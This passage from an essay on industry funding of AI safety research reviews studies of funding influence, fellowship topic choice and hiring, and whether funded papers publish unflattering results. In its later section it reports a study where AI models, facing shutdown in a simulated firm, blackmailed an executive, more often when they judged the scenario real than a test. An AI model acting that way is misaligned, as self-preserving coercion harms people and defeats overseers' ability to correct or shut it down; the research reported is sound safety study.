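Later work has used much larger samples. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) examined 78,187 papers on language processing and 701 researchers' résumés. They found that industry's presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) studied almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from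 under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers were more likely to become highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another.

Good researchers attract both citations and company money, so the citation gap doesn't prove that funding brings more attention. The papers' citing of one another is more troubling, because a group that reads mostly its own work can go a long time without hearing outside objections.

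Two recent studies look more closely at the content of research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a product, including bias, addictive features and errors in medical advice.

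*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) covers a neighbouring field. It found that about half of the papers on social media in top journals had authors with ties to the industry that they could have disclosed, and most of those papers didn't disclose them. Research with such ties was less likely to examine the effects of the platforms' own large-scale features. This is only a correlation, and companies may prefer to work with people who already study other things. The undisclosed ties fit what Kasenda and colleagues found in medicine, and are another reason to treat any count based on acknowledgements as a minimum.

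None of these studies examined safety fellowships or compared funded with unfunded safety papers. They make it more plausible that funders influenced the choice of topics in the programs covered here, but they do not show that this happened.

### Topics, mentors and jobs

A funder can influence research by choosing the projects, even if it never edits a manuscript. Anthropic has the most direct control, because its mentors pitch the ideas and fellows choose among them. Its listed research areas cover oversight, robustness, interpretability, security, model welfare and deliberately misaligned test models. Mentors are unlikely to pitch a study of whether Anthropic has kept its safety commitments, though the economics and policy stream could in principle accommodate one.

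The topics that companies fund also overlap. Scalable oversight and interpretability were priorities for both OpenAI's Fast Grants and Anthropic's fellowship. Anthropic now lists Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the grants, as a potential mentor. When the same few people decide what several labs will fund, a question that doesn't interest them can go unfunded at all of those labs.

Choosing which projects to fund gives grant-makers similar power with less day-to-day involvement. OpenAI chose fewer than 2% of Fast Grants applicants, the Alignment Project about 7%, and the AI Safety Fund at most 11% in its second round. None has published its rejected proposals, which is normal and protects applicants, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether critical projects did worse than others.

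The traced papers suggest that OpenAI controlled topics only loosely once it had made a grant. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* surveys the technical tools that governments and others would need to oversee AI, a topic far removed from weak-to-strong generalization. The two Princeton grantees studied how attackers get around a model's safety training. They acknowledge in their paper that a better understanding of these failures might help people jailbreak models but argue that open research is still worthwhile, which is a documented case of Fast Grants recipients making that judgment themselves.

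Mentors can affect a project while it is under way by suggesting experiments, deciding which results look promising and helping to write the text. Most of this is ordinary supervision and improves the paper. But it can also affect framing, which is where the Cochrane reviewers found that conclusions did not always match results, and a review of the final manuscript would not reveal that influence.

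Fellows who hope for a job at Anthropic have some reason to avoid a dispute with the company, and many fellows are hired. If over 35% of about 200 fellows have joined, that is more than 70 people. The older figure of "over 40%" in the job posting counts offers, so it isn't directly comparable, although Blockchain.News also relayed 40% as the share of the first cohort that joined.

But Anthropic also wants to hire people who find real problems, so a fellow who discovers a serious flaw in Claude has probably improved their chances of being hired. The pressure would be greatest for a paper that criticised the company's decisions or honesty, because the program doesn't hire people for finding those faults.

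Hiring can also change who controls a paper. Research often continues after a four-month fellowship ends, and a fellow who joins Anthropic with an unfinished draft would presumably need the company's clearance to publish it, even if the fellowship contract had left the fellow free to publish. Anthropic doesn't report how many papers fellows finished after it hired them.

The funder's interest may affect the field more than it affects any one paper. Anthropic's program trains people who could have become independent critics, and the company then hires more than a third of them. Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows find safety work elsewhere, so the field outside the company also gains researchers. Without the program, some of the people Anthropic hired might never have worked on safety.

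### Unflattering findings about the funders' models

The best evidence against suppression is a study of models in simulated companies. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave each model control of a fictional firm's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, tying with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the highest rate in that test. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

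The detailed results were also unflattering to Anthropic. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or reveal personal information, it still used blackmail in 37% of runs. It used blackmail more often when it wrote that it thought the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it suspected a test (6.5%).

However, Anthropic had reported a month earlier, in Claude Opus 4's system card, that the model resorted to blackmail at a rate of 84% in a similar test. The paper therefore revealed little new about Claude, and it showed that competitors' models had the same problem, which suited a company that argues for stronger safety measures across the industry. The scenario was also contrived, since the researchers had deliberately blocked the model's other ways of reaching its goal, and they wrote that they had seen no such behaviour in real use. Publishing a 96% failure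 rate was still damaging, and newspapers around the world repeated it.

The AI Safety Fund has a comparable example in the SecureBio paper by Götting and colleagues. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions within their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. OpenAI is one of the fund's donors, and the result implies that its model could help someone with dangerous laboratory work. But the result also shows the model performing well, so the paper is a weaker test of the fund's tolerance for unfavourable findings than one that only exposed a failure.

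Other work came out in the funder's favour. Petri is a tool in which one AI model holds long test conversations with another and a third scores the transcripts for misconduct. Fellows and Anthropic staff used it in 2025 to compare 14 frontier models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The result may be correct, since Anthropic puts a lot of effort into preventing this kind of misconduct. But the people who designed the test and chose its 111 starting scenarios worked with Anthropic. A design choice can favour a sponsor without any false data, a risk Lundh and colleagues would recognise. Because Petri is open-source, other researchers can change the scenarios and rerun the test.

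These papers rule out a general policy of hiding bad results. They can't show how often a lab has delayed or dropped a particular result, just as the published antidepressant trials couldn't reveal the 22 that were never published. A stronger test would be a funded paper reporting a serious fault that the company had not already disclosed, that its competitors did not share, and that made its products look worse without making them look more capable. None of the traced papers meets all these conditions.
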